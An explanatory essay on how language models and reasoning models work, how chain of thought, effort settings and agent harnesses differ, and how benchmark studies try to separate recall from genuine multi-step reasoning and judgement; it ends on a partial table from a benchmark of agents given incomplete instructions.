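# Multi-step reasoning in AI models: how it differs from answering questions, where it is needed and how gains are measured

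## How a language model writes, and what a reasoning model adds

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a language model named GPT-6.2 Astra. A language model is a computer program that produces text, and customers use this one to write software, analyse documents and operate other programs. OpenAI recommends it for customers' hardest projects in the launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The company claims cleaner code and a higher standard in complex professional work, and says it believes the model is the best in the world for scientists. In September 2026 OpenAI described the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, among other things, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. OpenAI's developer documentation recommends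 "reasoning models" for complex problem solving, coding, science and tasks with many steps, and lists GPT-6.2 Astra as the one to start with.

These claims come from OpenAI, which built the model, charges for its use and chose which test results to announce. They may still be true, but judging them requires knowing how a language model writes and what developers changed when they began training models to reason.

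### Tokens, prediction and pretraining

A language model works on tokens, which are short units of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word or a long number breaks into several. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. Developers who build on a model pay for each token they send it and each token it produces.

A language model performs one operation, which is to take a sequence of tokens and compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To produce a reply, the software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 such rounds. Each prediction can draw on everything in the context window, which is the text the model can process at one time. The context window of a leading model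 of late 2026 holds about a million tokens.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set the weights in a phase called pretraining. They run the model over an enormous body of text, have it predict each token from the tokens before it, and adjust the weights so that the token that really came next receives a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, pretraining tries to make this sum as small as possible:

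L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each term is the penalty for one prediction. The penalty is zero if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose a hundred web pages contain the words "The capital of Australia is", and ninety continue with "Canberra" and ten with "Sydney". Under the formula, the total penalty is smallest when the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" a probability of 0.1. A model that put all its probability on the correct answer would do worse, because each of the ten mistaken pages would bring an infinite penalty. Pretraining therefore rewards the continuation that a writer would plausibly have produced, and it favors true statements only to the extent that writers make them.

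The training objective can still reward correctness. In a textbook, the text after "347 × 29 =" is nearly always the right product, so a model that could calculate would predict it better than one that could not. But the model has to produce the first digits of 10,063 immediately, with no room to work anything out. Much of what reasoning models add is a response to this difficulty.

The blog post *What exactly are “reasoning” and “thinking” models?* explains that a model fresh from pretraining responds to a question by continuing the text, and a plausible continuation is another question, as on an exam paper. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on examples of dialogue, then train it further to give replies that people find helpful. The model still generates one token at a time, but the likely continuation of a question is now an answer.

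### Chain of thought and reasoning models

If a school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 3 pencils to each of 23 pupils, how many are left? A model can write "15" immediately, but then it has to do the whole calculation before the first token of the answer. Or it can write out the steps: 7 × 12 = 84, 3 × 23 = 69, and 84 − 69 = 15. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. It helps because a model treats the tokens it has produced exactly as it treats the tokens of the user's question, so once it has written "84" and "69", only one subtraction remains.

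At first, users had to ask a model to write out its steps by adding an instruction such as "think step by step" to the question. This technique, known as chain-of-thought prompting, often improved the answers even though nobody had trained the models for it. However, the steps could read well and still be wrong.

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, without being prompted to, before it answers or acts. Developers get this behaviour mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, a procedure scores it, and the score determines how the model's weights change. For reasoning models, the procedure is often an automatic check, such as comparing the answer with a known one or running tests on code. According to OpenAI, the chain of thought helps a model plan, examine alternatives and use tools.

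Commercial products hide most of this text. OpenAI calls it "reasoning tokens" and says a single response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Its developer interface reports how many were used but does not show them, and OpenAI bills them at the ordinary output rate. The company suggests that newcomers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. At Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens, a response that used all 25,000 would cost one dollar. If the model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, the customer can pay for the work and receive no visible answer. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has a similar policy, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* notes that those two models never return their raw chain of thought.

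Companies market the text a reasoning model writes before its answer as "thinking", but that label does not show whether the process resembles human thought. In practice, it matters more that outsiders usually cannot read a commercial model's reasoning steps. To judge whether those steps were sound, they have to rely on the answer, the token count and any actions the model took along the way.

### Test-time compute and effort settings

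Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a request. Developers train a model once, but it uses test-time compute on every request, and the amount can vary. The usual way to use more is to let the chain of thought run longer. Another is to have the model make several attempts, then combine them or choose among them.

Users control the amount of reasoning mainly through an effort setting. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" through "minimal", "low", "medium", "high" and "xhigh" to "max", though a model may not support every level. At any given level, a model produces fewer reasoning tokens on a simple task than on a hard one. OpenAI suggests "low" for drafting and customer support, and "medium" for work that involves planning and judgement. It suggests "xhigh" for long research tasks and security reviews, but only when customers' own tests show a benefit that justifies the extra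 cost and delay.

Researchers described chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, published its training method and let users watch the chain of thought, which o1 had hidden. By late 2026 users of some flagship models could no longer switch reasoning off. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, thinking is always on in both models and in Claude Opus 5.5, and a request to disable it in Fable 5.2 returns an error. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion GPT-6.2 Sol likewise reject the effort setting "none".

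"Always on" means that users cannot turn thinking off in Fable 5.2. The model still determines when to think and how much, so an easy request may trigger little or no reasoning. Anthropic does let users turn thinking off in some recent models: in Claude Sonnet 5, and in Claude Opus 5 at effort "high" or below. Removing the option makes research harder, because the simplest way to find out what a chain of thought contributes is to run the same model with and without it. On the newest flagship models, outsiders can only compare more effort with less.

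### Chatbots, agents and harnesses

A chatbot takes a message and returns a message. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many turns and sees the results of its actions. In both cases the model only produces tokens, so an agent also needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs its actions.

An agent might be given the task of repairing a program that fails one of its tests. The harness sends the model the task and a description of the available tools, such as one that opens files and one that runs commands. The model writes some reasoning and then a request, in an agreed format, to open a particular file. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the context. The model may then write a request to change a line and rerun the test. The harness does both and adds the result, which may be another failure. This loop continues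 until the model writes a final message or the harness stops it. An agent may take many more actions that depend on a mistaken edit before anyone sees it, whereas a chatbot's user can object to a mistake on reading the reply.

Differences between harnesses affect what a model can accomplish. Long tasks can outgrow a context window of a million tokens, and a common remedy is compaction, in which a summary replaces the older material. InfoQ (2026) describes an experimental alternative in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that came with GPT-6 Astra. The agent keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for a requirement or test result that a summary might have dropped. OpenAI also updated what it calls the "Codex harness" alongside GPT-6 Astra to make operating a computer faster. The speed gain it announced came from the new harness and the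 new model together, so the model alone does not account for all of it.

An agent's behaviour also depends partly on its written instructions and the tools its developer provides, so two companies could buy the same model and end up with agents that behave quite differently. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* summarises the instructions that OpenAI suggests for long tasks. The model should make reasonable assumptions that it can reverse, state them and carry on, but stop to ask when the scope changes substantially, when it cannot proceed or when a decision belongs to the user. It should also check before any action that it cannot undo. The model can use a tool to ask the user a question while it continues with other work, but the application's developer has to define that tool and display the question.

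Effort settings can also affect whether an agent starts other model runs to check its work. Anthropic observed that Fable 5.2, in a coding product at the higher effort levels, sometimes had its work reviewed by subagents, which are additional runs of a model with their own task. Its predecessor had not done this on the same tasks. These reviews also use test-time compute, and Anthropic warns that subagents can account for a large part of a session's cost.

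### Benchmarks

Nearly all the evidence for claims like OpenAI's comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so people can compare models on the same work. The tasks may be questions with one correct answer, or assignments that take an agent hours. Among the benchmarks in OpenAI's announcement, Agents' Last Exam consists of multi-step professional tasks, Terminal-Bench-Science consists of scientific work that models do by typing commands to a computer, and Harvey LAB-AA consists of legal assignments based on a collection of source documents.

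A model could look dependable under one scoring rule and poor under another, even with the same output. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the legal benchmark's main measure gives no points to work that contains a serious factual mistake, for example a citation that the model made up. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI reported a measure that gives partial credit for unfinished or imperfect work. For a spreadsheet analysis benchmark, it reported the share of questions that Astra answered correctly on all five attempts, a much stricter standard than one success.

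A benchmark result also depends on the model's effort setting, the harness and the set of tasks. IBTimes UK notes that in OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, Astra ran at "xhigh" and Fable at its maximum setting. It also notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model took over. Neither difference shows that the comparison favours OpenAI, because the two companies' effort scales have no common unit and the nine excluded tasks could have raised or lowered Fable's score.

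## Fluency, recall and reasoning told apart

A benchmark score counts right answers, which a model can reach in different ways. Fluency is producing well-formed, natural-sounding text, whether or not it is right. Recall is giving a fact the model stored during training, without working anything out. Reasoning is reaching an answer through intermediate results, each of which depends on earlier ones. Writing "The capital of Australia is Sydney" takes only fluency, while correctly naming Canberra also takes recall. The pencil problem takes reasoning because the model has to find both 84 and 69 before it can subtract one from the other.

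A new model may score higher than its predecessor because it reasons better, but writing more clearly for human graders or storing more facts can also raise its score without any improvement in reasoning.

### Formal and functional competence

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) divide linguistic competence into two kinds. Formal competence is getting the form of a language right, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, or that "the dogs in the bedroom" takes "are" even though "bedroom" is singular. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which draws on abilities that are not specific to language, including logical and mathematical reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and social understanding. Mahowald and colleagues warn against the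 common inference that whatever is good at language is also good at thinking.

Their main evidence comes from the human brain. A network of regions, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language, yet some can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems.

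Language models show a similar gap. One test presents pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model trained on about as much text as a child might encounter scored 86%, and people scored 89%. But a model can use a construction such as "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly and still have trouble inferring that the semantics has improved when told that the syntax has.

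*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) disputes the distinction between formal and functional competence, objecting that brain damage can separate two abilities in some people even if the two did not develop separately in everyone else. That is a fair point about human minds, but judging a model's output only requires knowing that formal competence can be present without functional competence.

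Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of their day to be near human level in formal competence in English but patchy in functional competence. They wrote before OpenAI released o1, so their judgment of functional competence is dated. Their distinction is too coarse to identify reasoning, because functional competence includes both knowing facts and working things out. Separating the two requires a definition of "better at reasoning". It could mean more right answers, longer chains of thought, valid intermediate steps, or success on problems unlike those in the training data.

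### More right answers

A model can give more right answers just by storing more facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Of the four models from Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest, with 1 billion weights, had failed to store 85% of the facts, and the largest, with 27 billion, had failed to store 23%. A factual benchmark would favour the larger model even if it were no better at reasoning.

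A model that met a maths problem and its solution in training may be able to reproduce both, even though maths problems seem to demand some working. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. They gave two small models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama3.1-8B, from Meta. A model that has never seen a problem should rarely complete it word for word. The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly.

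| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

AIME is a yearly American school competition, and Qwen2.5 came out after the 2024 contest and before the 2025 one. Given only part of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5 still answered 53.6% correctly. On LiveMathBench, it answered 2% correctly.

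This helps to explain why other researchers had found that Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose under reinforcement learning even when rewards were given at random, regardless of whether a solution was right. Wu, Zhang and colleagues reproduced the rise in Qwen but found little or no benefit in Llama. Much of the apparent gain came from Qwen adapting to the format of the test, and they attribute the rest mainly to memory. To test this, they wrote a program called RandomCalculation, which generates new arithmetic expressions of any length, and trained Qwen on those. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved accuracy, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

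So a score on a familiar maths benchmark can rise without any gain in reasoning. The audit covered small models from 2024, and its results differed between Qwen and Llama, so contamination may vary from model to model.

### Longer chains of thought

The length of a chain of thought is an unreliable measure of reasoning on questions that require none, although reasoning tokens are easy to count.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models answered factual questions without being able to search for answers. Half of the questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection of 1,000 items from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. About 90% of the items in the selection require only a single fact.

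Reasoning still raised accuracy in all three models. It also raised pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and in some cases nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Questions labeled as needing reasoning or several steps did not benefit more than the others, though there were too few of them for a firm comparison.

To test whether the content of the chain mattered, the researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 20.6% with reasoning off and 26.2% with this filler. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the extra length accounted for some of the gain. More filler helped up to about 2,048 tokens, but results got worse at 4,096 and beyond. Length is therefore a poor measure of reasoning, since text with no reasoning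 steps can raise accuracy and adding more of it can lower accuracy again.

Filler never did as well as the model's own chain of thought, which usually listed facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues extracted those facts, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. The facts work as reminders, since the answer can't be derived from them the way 15 can be derived by subtracting 69 from 84. Chains containing an invented fact were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

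A model may store a fact and still need a reminder to recall it. Calderon and colleagues tested storage and access separately. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, covering two wordings and both directions. For instance, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

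By these standards, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. When answering questions without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. With thinking, that share fell to 11–12%. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had stored, compared with 84.6% for the most-visited pages. Across the reasoning models in the study, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those it had not stored.

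For simple factual questions, the best explanation of the benefit is that writing more helps a model recall facts it has already learned. The evidence is limited because the two studies share authors at Google Research and the second takes its facts only from Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found more invented facts when models think, so the effect on accuracy remains in dispute. Chain length is still a poor measure of reasoning, because a model can write more and get more answers right while improving only at recall.

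### Valid intermediate steps

A stricter definition of reasoning requires each step in the chain of thought to be valid. Outsiders often cannot check this in commercial models, which hide the chain. Even a fully visible chain with no errors may not show whether the model reasoned, because the steps it writes may not be the ones that produced its answer.

One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the original problem word for word, then wrote a full and correct solution ending in 7. It may have worked out the solution or recited it along with the question, and the steps would be valid either way.

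It is also unclear what "valid" covers. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) inserted irrelevant remarks into school maths problems in *GSM-Symbolic*. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, doubled 44 to get 88 but then subtracted the five smaller kiwis, which gave 83 for Sunday and a total of 185.

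All the arithmetic in that answer is correct, so a checker that tested each calculation separately would pass it. A better checker would reject the subtraction because small kiwis still count toward the total. But that checker would have to work out which facts matter to the question, which is much of what makes the problem hard. A wrong step is a good reason to distrust an answer, but valid steps do not show that the model chose the right steps or worked them out for itself.

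### Success on unfamiliar problems

One way to keep a model from relying on stored solutions is to change the problem so that they no longer fit. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 tasks that language models could already do to some degree, keeping the general procedure but altering a rule. In base 9, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8, so 27 + 15 makes 43. A model should cope with this if it has learned how to add and carry, but struggle if it has learned only the usual sums. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4, the strongest model tested, when told to think step by step.

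| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Usual accuracy | Altered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a program returns | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises mostly fit common sense | Premises contradict it | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% |

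On the chess task, guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4 mostly understood the new rules. It was right 90% of the time when asked for the number that follows a given number in base 9, so misunderstanding cannot explain most of its drop in accuracy on addition. Written steps raised accuracy from 23.4% to 38.6% in base 9 but lowered it from 82.3% to 60.2% in base 8. Worked examples helped much more. With 16 in the prompt, GPT-4 reached 88.4% in base 9, compared with 99.9% in base 10.

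A model that could only recite would not improve that much from examples. Wu, Qiu and colleagues found that models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under altered ones, and concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

Mirzadeh and colleagues made smaller changes. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, and turned each into a template with variables for the names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question, then made harder sets by adding clauses. In one template, the price of a phone call changes after ten minutes. The hardest version adds a second price change and a discount on bills over $10. A separate set, called NoOp, contains irrelevant remarks like the one about small kiwis. The table gives average accuracy for three of the 25 models.

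| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

GSM-Symbolic suggested that language models match patterns from their training data and are incapable of genuine formal reasoning. Critics argued that the paper used the wrong statistical test to compare the original questions with the renumbered ones, and its authors concede that the differences are not significant under the test the critics prefer. The losses on NoOp are much larger, but a person who expects every detail in a school problem to matter could make the same mistake, so a wrong answer there does not prove that the model was only matching patterns.

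These results are now dated, since the models are from 2023 and 2024, but later work suggests that the weakness did not disappear at once. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models, with 7 billion and 3 billion weights, after reinforcement learning. When a problem's premises contradicted what the models had memorised, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller. Both tended to use the memorised fact instead of the premise.

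*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests larger models with open-ended questions about the consequences of an imagined change to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first and second of six leading models, but all six were far from perfect. They did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine what would follow. These answers have to be graded for quality, so the result is not comparable with a score for base-9 addition. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to the top two models.

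Unfamiliar problems are a better test of reasoning than the other three candidates, but they do not define it. An altered problem may simply be harder. For example, someone who knows a melody in C major and has to name a note from it in another key may need to remember the note and then shift it, which adds a step. It is also difficult to know what is unfamiliar to a model. GPT-4 added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, probably because the first two are more common in its training text.

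Thinking can improve recall on unfamiliar questions too. When Calderon and colleagues asked for facts in the opposite direction to the Wikipedia text, thinking raised GPT-5's recall of stored facts by 19 points, although each question needed only one fact. Defining reasoning by the unfamiliarity of the question would also exclude reasoning on familiar tasks. An accountant filling in a hundredth tax return is still reasoning, because each figure depends on earlier ones.

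A more defensible standard would use problems with new details, so that a stored answer won't help, and include versions with increasing numbers of dependent steps. A model that has merely stored more facts or answers should still lose accuracy as the number of steps grows. RandomCalculation meets both conditions, and the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy on it fell steadily as the expressions got longer.

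The templates of Mirzadeh and colleagues come close to meeting these conditions, and on them o1-preview, an early reasoning model, held up better than GPT-4o. When two clauses were added to the problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.0%, while o1-preview's stayed about level, at 92.7% before and 94.0% after. Both models had received the same worked examples and the same instruction to go step by step, so writing out the working does not fully explain the difference. This is reasonable evidence of a gain in reasoning on school mathematics, though OpenAI may have changed more than the reasoning training between the two models. The gain was limited even there, since adding an irrelevant remark still lowered o1-preview's accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

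## What makes a task multi-step, and what makes it a matter of judgement

Adding dependent steps makes a problem a better test of reasoning, but it does not always make the problem much harder, and it may not add any need for judgement. OpenAI uses words such as "complex" and "multistep" for the work that GPT-6.2 Astra does well. Those words could mean that the work has many steps, that each step is hard, or that the work requires choices that no rule settles. A model can get better at handling one of these without getting better at the others.

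### Steps, difficulty and judgement

The number of dependent steps in a task is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. A sheet of 40 separate sums has 40 steps but no chain, since a mistake in one sum doesn't affect the others. The difficulty of a step is how likely a given person or model is to get it wrong when the results of all earlier steps are correct. Judgement is choosing between options by weighing several considerations when no stated rule settles the choice.

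Adding two 40-digit numbers takes about 40 steps in sequence, because each column may need a carry from the column to its right. Every step is easy and fully determined by the rules of addition, so the only way to get a wrong answer is to make a mistake in carrying out a step.

An editor who decides to cut the last paragraph of an essay makes a single choice, but it is a matter of judgement. The paragraph may repeat the argument but also contain the best sentence in the essay, and no rule of editing settles which matters more, so two good editors could disagree. Reading the essay takes many mental steps, but breaking the decision into smaller steps would not provide such a rule.

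One graduate-level science question is how many atoms in hydrogen gas at 10,000 kelvin are in the first excited state for every atom in the ground state. A student has to recall that the excited state lies 10.2 electronvolts higher and contains four times as many quantum states, and recall the formula that relates energy to temperature. The student then works out that the typical thermal energy is 0.86 electronvolts and calculates 4 × e^(−10.2/0.86), which gives about 3 excited atoms for every 100,000 in the ground state. The chain is short and each step needs specialist knowledge, but the question needs no judgement because everyone who works correctly gets the same answer.

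### Ill-structured problems

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, tried to pin down what the editor's kind of problem lacks. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, calls a problem well structured to the extent that it meets six conditions:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
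3. The solver can represent the possible moves from one state to another.
4. The solver can represent any knowledge it may acquire about the problem.
5. If the solver acts on the outside world, it can predict the effects of its actions with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and searching.

Long addition meets all six criteria, but designing a house falls well short. An architect starts with a family's needs and a budget, and has no test for identifying the right design. The possible materials range from wood to ice, so nobody could list all the options in advance. Even a careful model of the building predicts its behaviour imperfectly. Simon points out that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which Wright presumably did not intend.

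Tasks need judgement mainly because they fail the first condition. If there is a definite test, solvers can try options until one passes, but otherwise they have to weigh the merits of each option against the others. The sixth condition matters too, because a test is little help if it is impractical to run. In chess there is a best move in principle, but in most positions no player can calculate far enough to prove which move it is.

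The architect copes by dividing the house into parts. The heating system, for instance, has to keep the house at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside, and an engineer can check whether it does. Simon describes the whole design as "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large". But the parts interact. An architect working on the roof may undo an earlier solution for the heating, having forgotten the reason for it. The finished design can pass every test the architect remembers to apply at the end and still violate a requirement that it met halfway through.

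Simon saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. He argued that the problems people meet in the world are ill-structured, and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. Benchmark designers do much of this preparation when they choose the goal, collect the files and fix the scoring rule. A model's score shows how well it works on the prepared problem, and may reveal little about whether it could have done the preparation itself.

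Simon also claimed that artificial intelligence would need no new kind of process to handle such problems. A program could work on one small, well-structured piece at a time while a large memory brought up new requirements as they became relevant. He admitted that researchers had little experience with such memories. Reed revisited the claim after more than 40 years of further research and still distinguishes puzzles, which have a defined start, goal and set of moves, from design problems, which leave much of this unspecified.

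Rittel and Webber were less optimistic than Simon. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, published the same year (1973), they called social policy problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems that science handles. They argued that nobody can describe wicked problems definitively and that a pluralistic society has no objective definition of fairness. Their argument is weaker for most commercial work, where a client can at least accept or reject the result.

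### From a report to an accepted fix

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells a coding agent that order totals are sometimes wrong by one cent and asks it to fix them. The cause is that the shop's checkout and invoice programs round sales tax at different points. A customer buys three notebooks at $4.95 each, with 8% sales tax. The checkout program calculates the tax on each notebook as $0.396, rounds it to $0.40, and charges $16.05 for the order. The invoice program calculates the tax on the whole $14.85 as $1.188, rounds it to $1.19, and prints a total of $16.04. The mismatch appears only in some orders. If the notebooks cost $5.00 each, the tax on each would be exactly $0.40 and both programs would give $16.20.

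The agent knows none of this when it starts, and the table shows one way the job could go. Inference here means a single step of reasoning, in which the agent draws a conclusion from information it already has.

| Step | What the agent does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chooses to look at past orders before reading the code | Judgement |
| 2 | Compares records and finds that some checkout totals are a cent above the invoice | Inference |
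| 3 | Remembers that programs may store decimals inexactly, or round tax per item or per order | Recall |
| 4 | Works out which of these causes would produce exactly the mismatches in the records | Inference |
| 5 | Finds both calculations in the code and traces how they give $16.05 and $16.04 | Inference |
| 6 | Chooses which total should count as correct | Judgement |
| 7 | Chooses between correcting one program and giving both a shared calculation | Judgement |
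| 8 | Works out the necessary code changes, makes them and runs the tests | Inference |
| 9 | Chooses whether refunds and past orders belong to the job | Judgement |
| 10 | Concludes that the work is ready and reports what it has left alone | Judgement |

The owner's goal is unclear because the owner said "wrong" without saying which total is right. Suppose the local tax rules allow both methods. The accountant's books may follow the invoices, but customers have already paid the checkout amounts. If the law required one method, or the owner had named one, step 6 would need only recall or a search. How much judgement a task needs therefore depends on what other people have already decided and written down.

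The agent also has to look for information that a science question would usually supply. The important facts are spread across order records and two separate programs, and the agent has to choose where to look before it knows what it will find.

Some choices rule out others. If the agent rounds tax once per order, the $1.19 no longer divides evenly among three notebooks, so a customer who returns them one at a time must get back 40, 40 and 39 cents in tax. Someone then has to decide the order of those refunds. Sending one-cent corrections to past customers would be harder to undo than editing code. Simon makes the same point about chess, where a player can take back an imagined move but not one made on the board.

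Feedback may come late. The tests run in seconds, but the accountant may not find a missed case until closing the books at month's end. Nothing in the shop's software signals that the work is finished, either. The tests can pass while refunds still use the old method, because nobody wrote a test for refunds. The fix is complete when the owner accepts it, and the agent has to estimate what the owner will accept.

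### Kant's regress of rules

The shop's owner could try to remove the need for judgement by writing more rules. For example, OpenAI's suggested instructions for long tasks tell the model to stop and ask if the scope changes substantially. The agent would then have to judge whether adding refunds is a substantial change. The owner could define a substantial change as one that affects more than ten files, but the agent would still have to decide whether automatically generated files count.

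The philosopher Immanuel Kant gave a general argument that this process has to stop somewhere. He defined judgement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology*, as the capacity to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule. The argument can run as follows:

1. To apply a rule, a person has to determine whether the case at hand falls under it.
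2. If a rule always governed that determination, there would have to be a second rule for applying the first.
3. Applying the second rule would require a third, and so on without end.
4. People do apply rules, and nobody works through an endless series of them first.
5. So at some point people apply a rule without another rule that tells them how.

The argument's conclusion is only that applying rules must eventually rest on something other than more rules, and a trained tendency to sort cases could be that something. Developers can train a model on messages that people have labelled urgent or not urgent until it sorts new messages well, without anyone having defined urgency. This example is consistent with the argument, but it is a good objection to anyone who uses the argument to show that machines cannot judge.

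A model does follow rules in the sense that a computer produces every token by fixed arithmetic, but those rules only specify how to multiply and add numbers and don't define what counts as urgent. The computer also carries out the arithmetic without having to interpret the rules first, so no regress begins.

The argument does show that instructions can't remove the need for judgement. An owner can reduce that need by writing a longer brief, but some case will always depend on how the agent applies the brief. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model applies it well.

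### When expert judgement is reliable

Research on human experts suggests when to expect good judgement. Daniel Kahneman had studied systematic errors in people's intuitions, while Gary Klein had studied how skilled people make decisions in real situations. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that the likely quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities.

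A predictable environment offers cues that have a stable relationship to what happens next. *Expertise*, a set of course notes by Collins, explains that chess and poker offer such cues. Luck affects every hand of poker, but better play still wins more often. The stock market offers few such cues, because a share's price should already reflect any public information about its future. Long experience of picking shares therefore does not make someone's intuitions about them reliable.

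An expert may also judge well in one part of a job and badly in another. The psychologist James Shanteau listed professions in which experts perform well and professions in which they perform poorly, and lecture slides from UC Irvine note that auditors, nurses and physicians appear on both lists. The slides add that mechanical rules can outperform human judgement both when cues are weak and when the environment is highly predictable.

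Kahneman and Klein wrote about people, but their conditions concern the information available to a learner, so they plausibly apply to models too. A model can practise repairing code with a test result after every attempt. It gets far less practice at predicting whether a particular owner will accept a repair, and it may find out weeks later or never. On this view, a model could become excellent at steps 4 and 5 of the shop job while remaining mediocre at steps 6 and 9.

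### Agents with incomplete instructions

Experiments with deliberately incomplete instructions support that expectation. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries. In each task, they made three to five necessary pieces of information missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One query, for example, called for a count of "quick" pit stops in motor racing without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answered only if a question matched one of the gaps. The table gives pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

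| Model | Database queries, full information | Database queries, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
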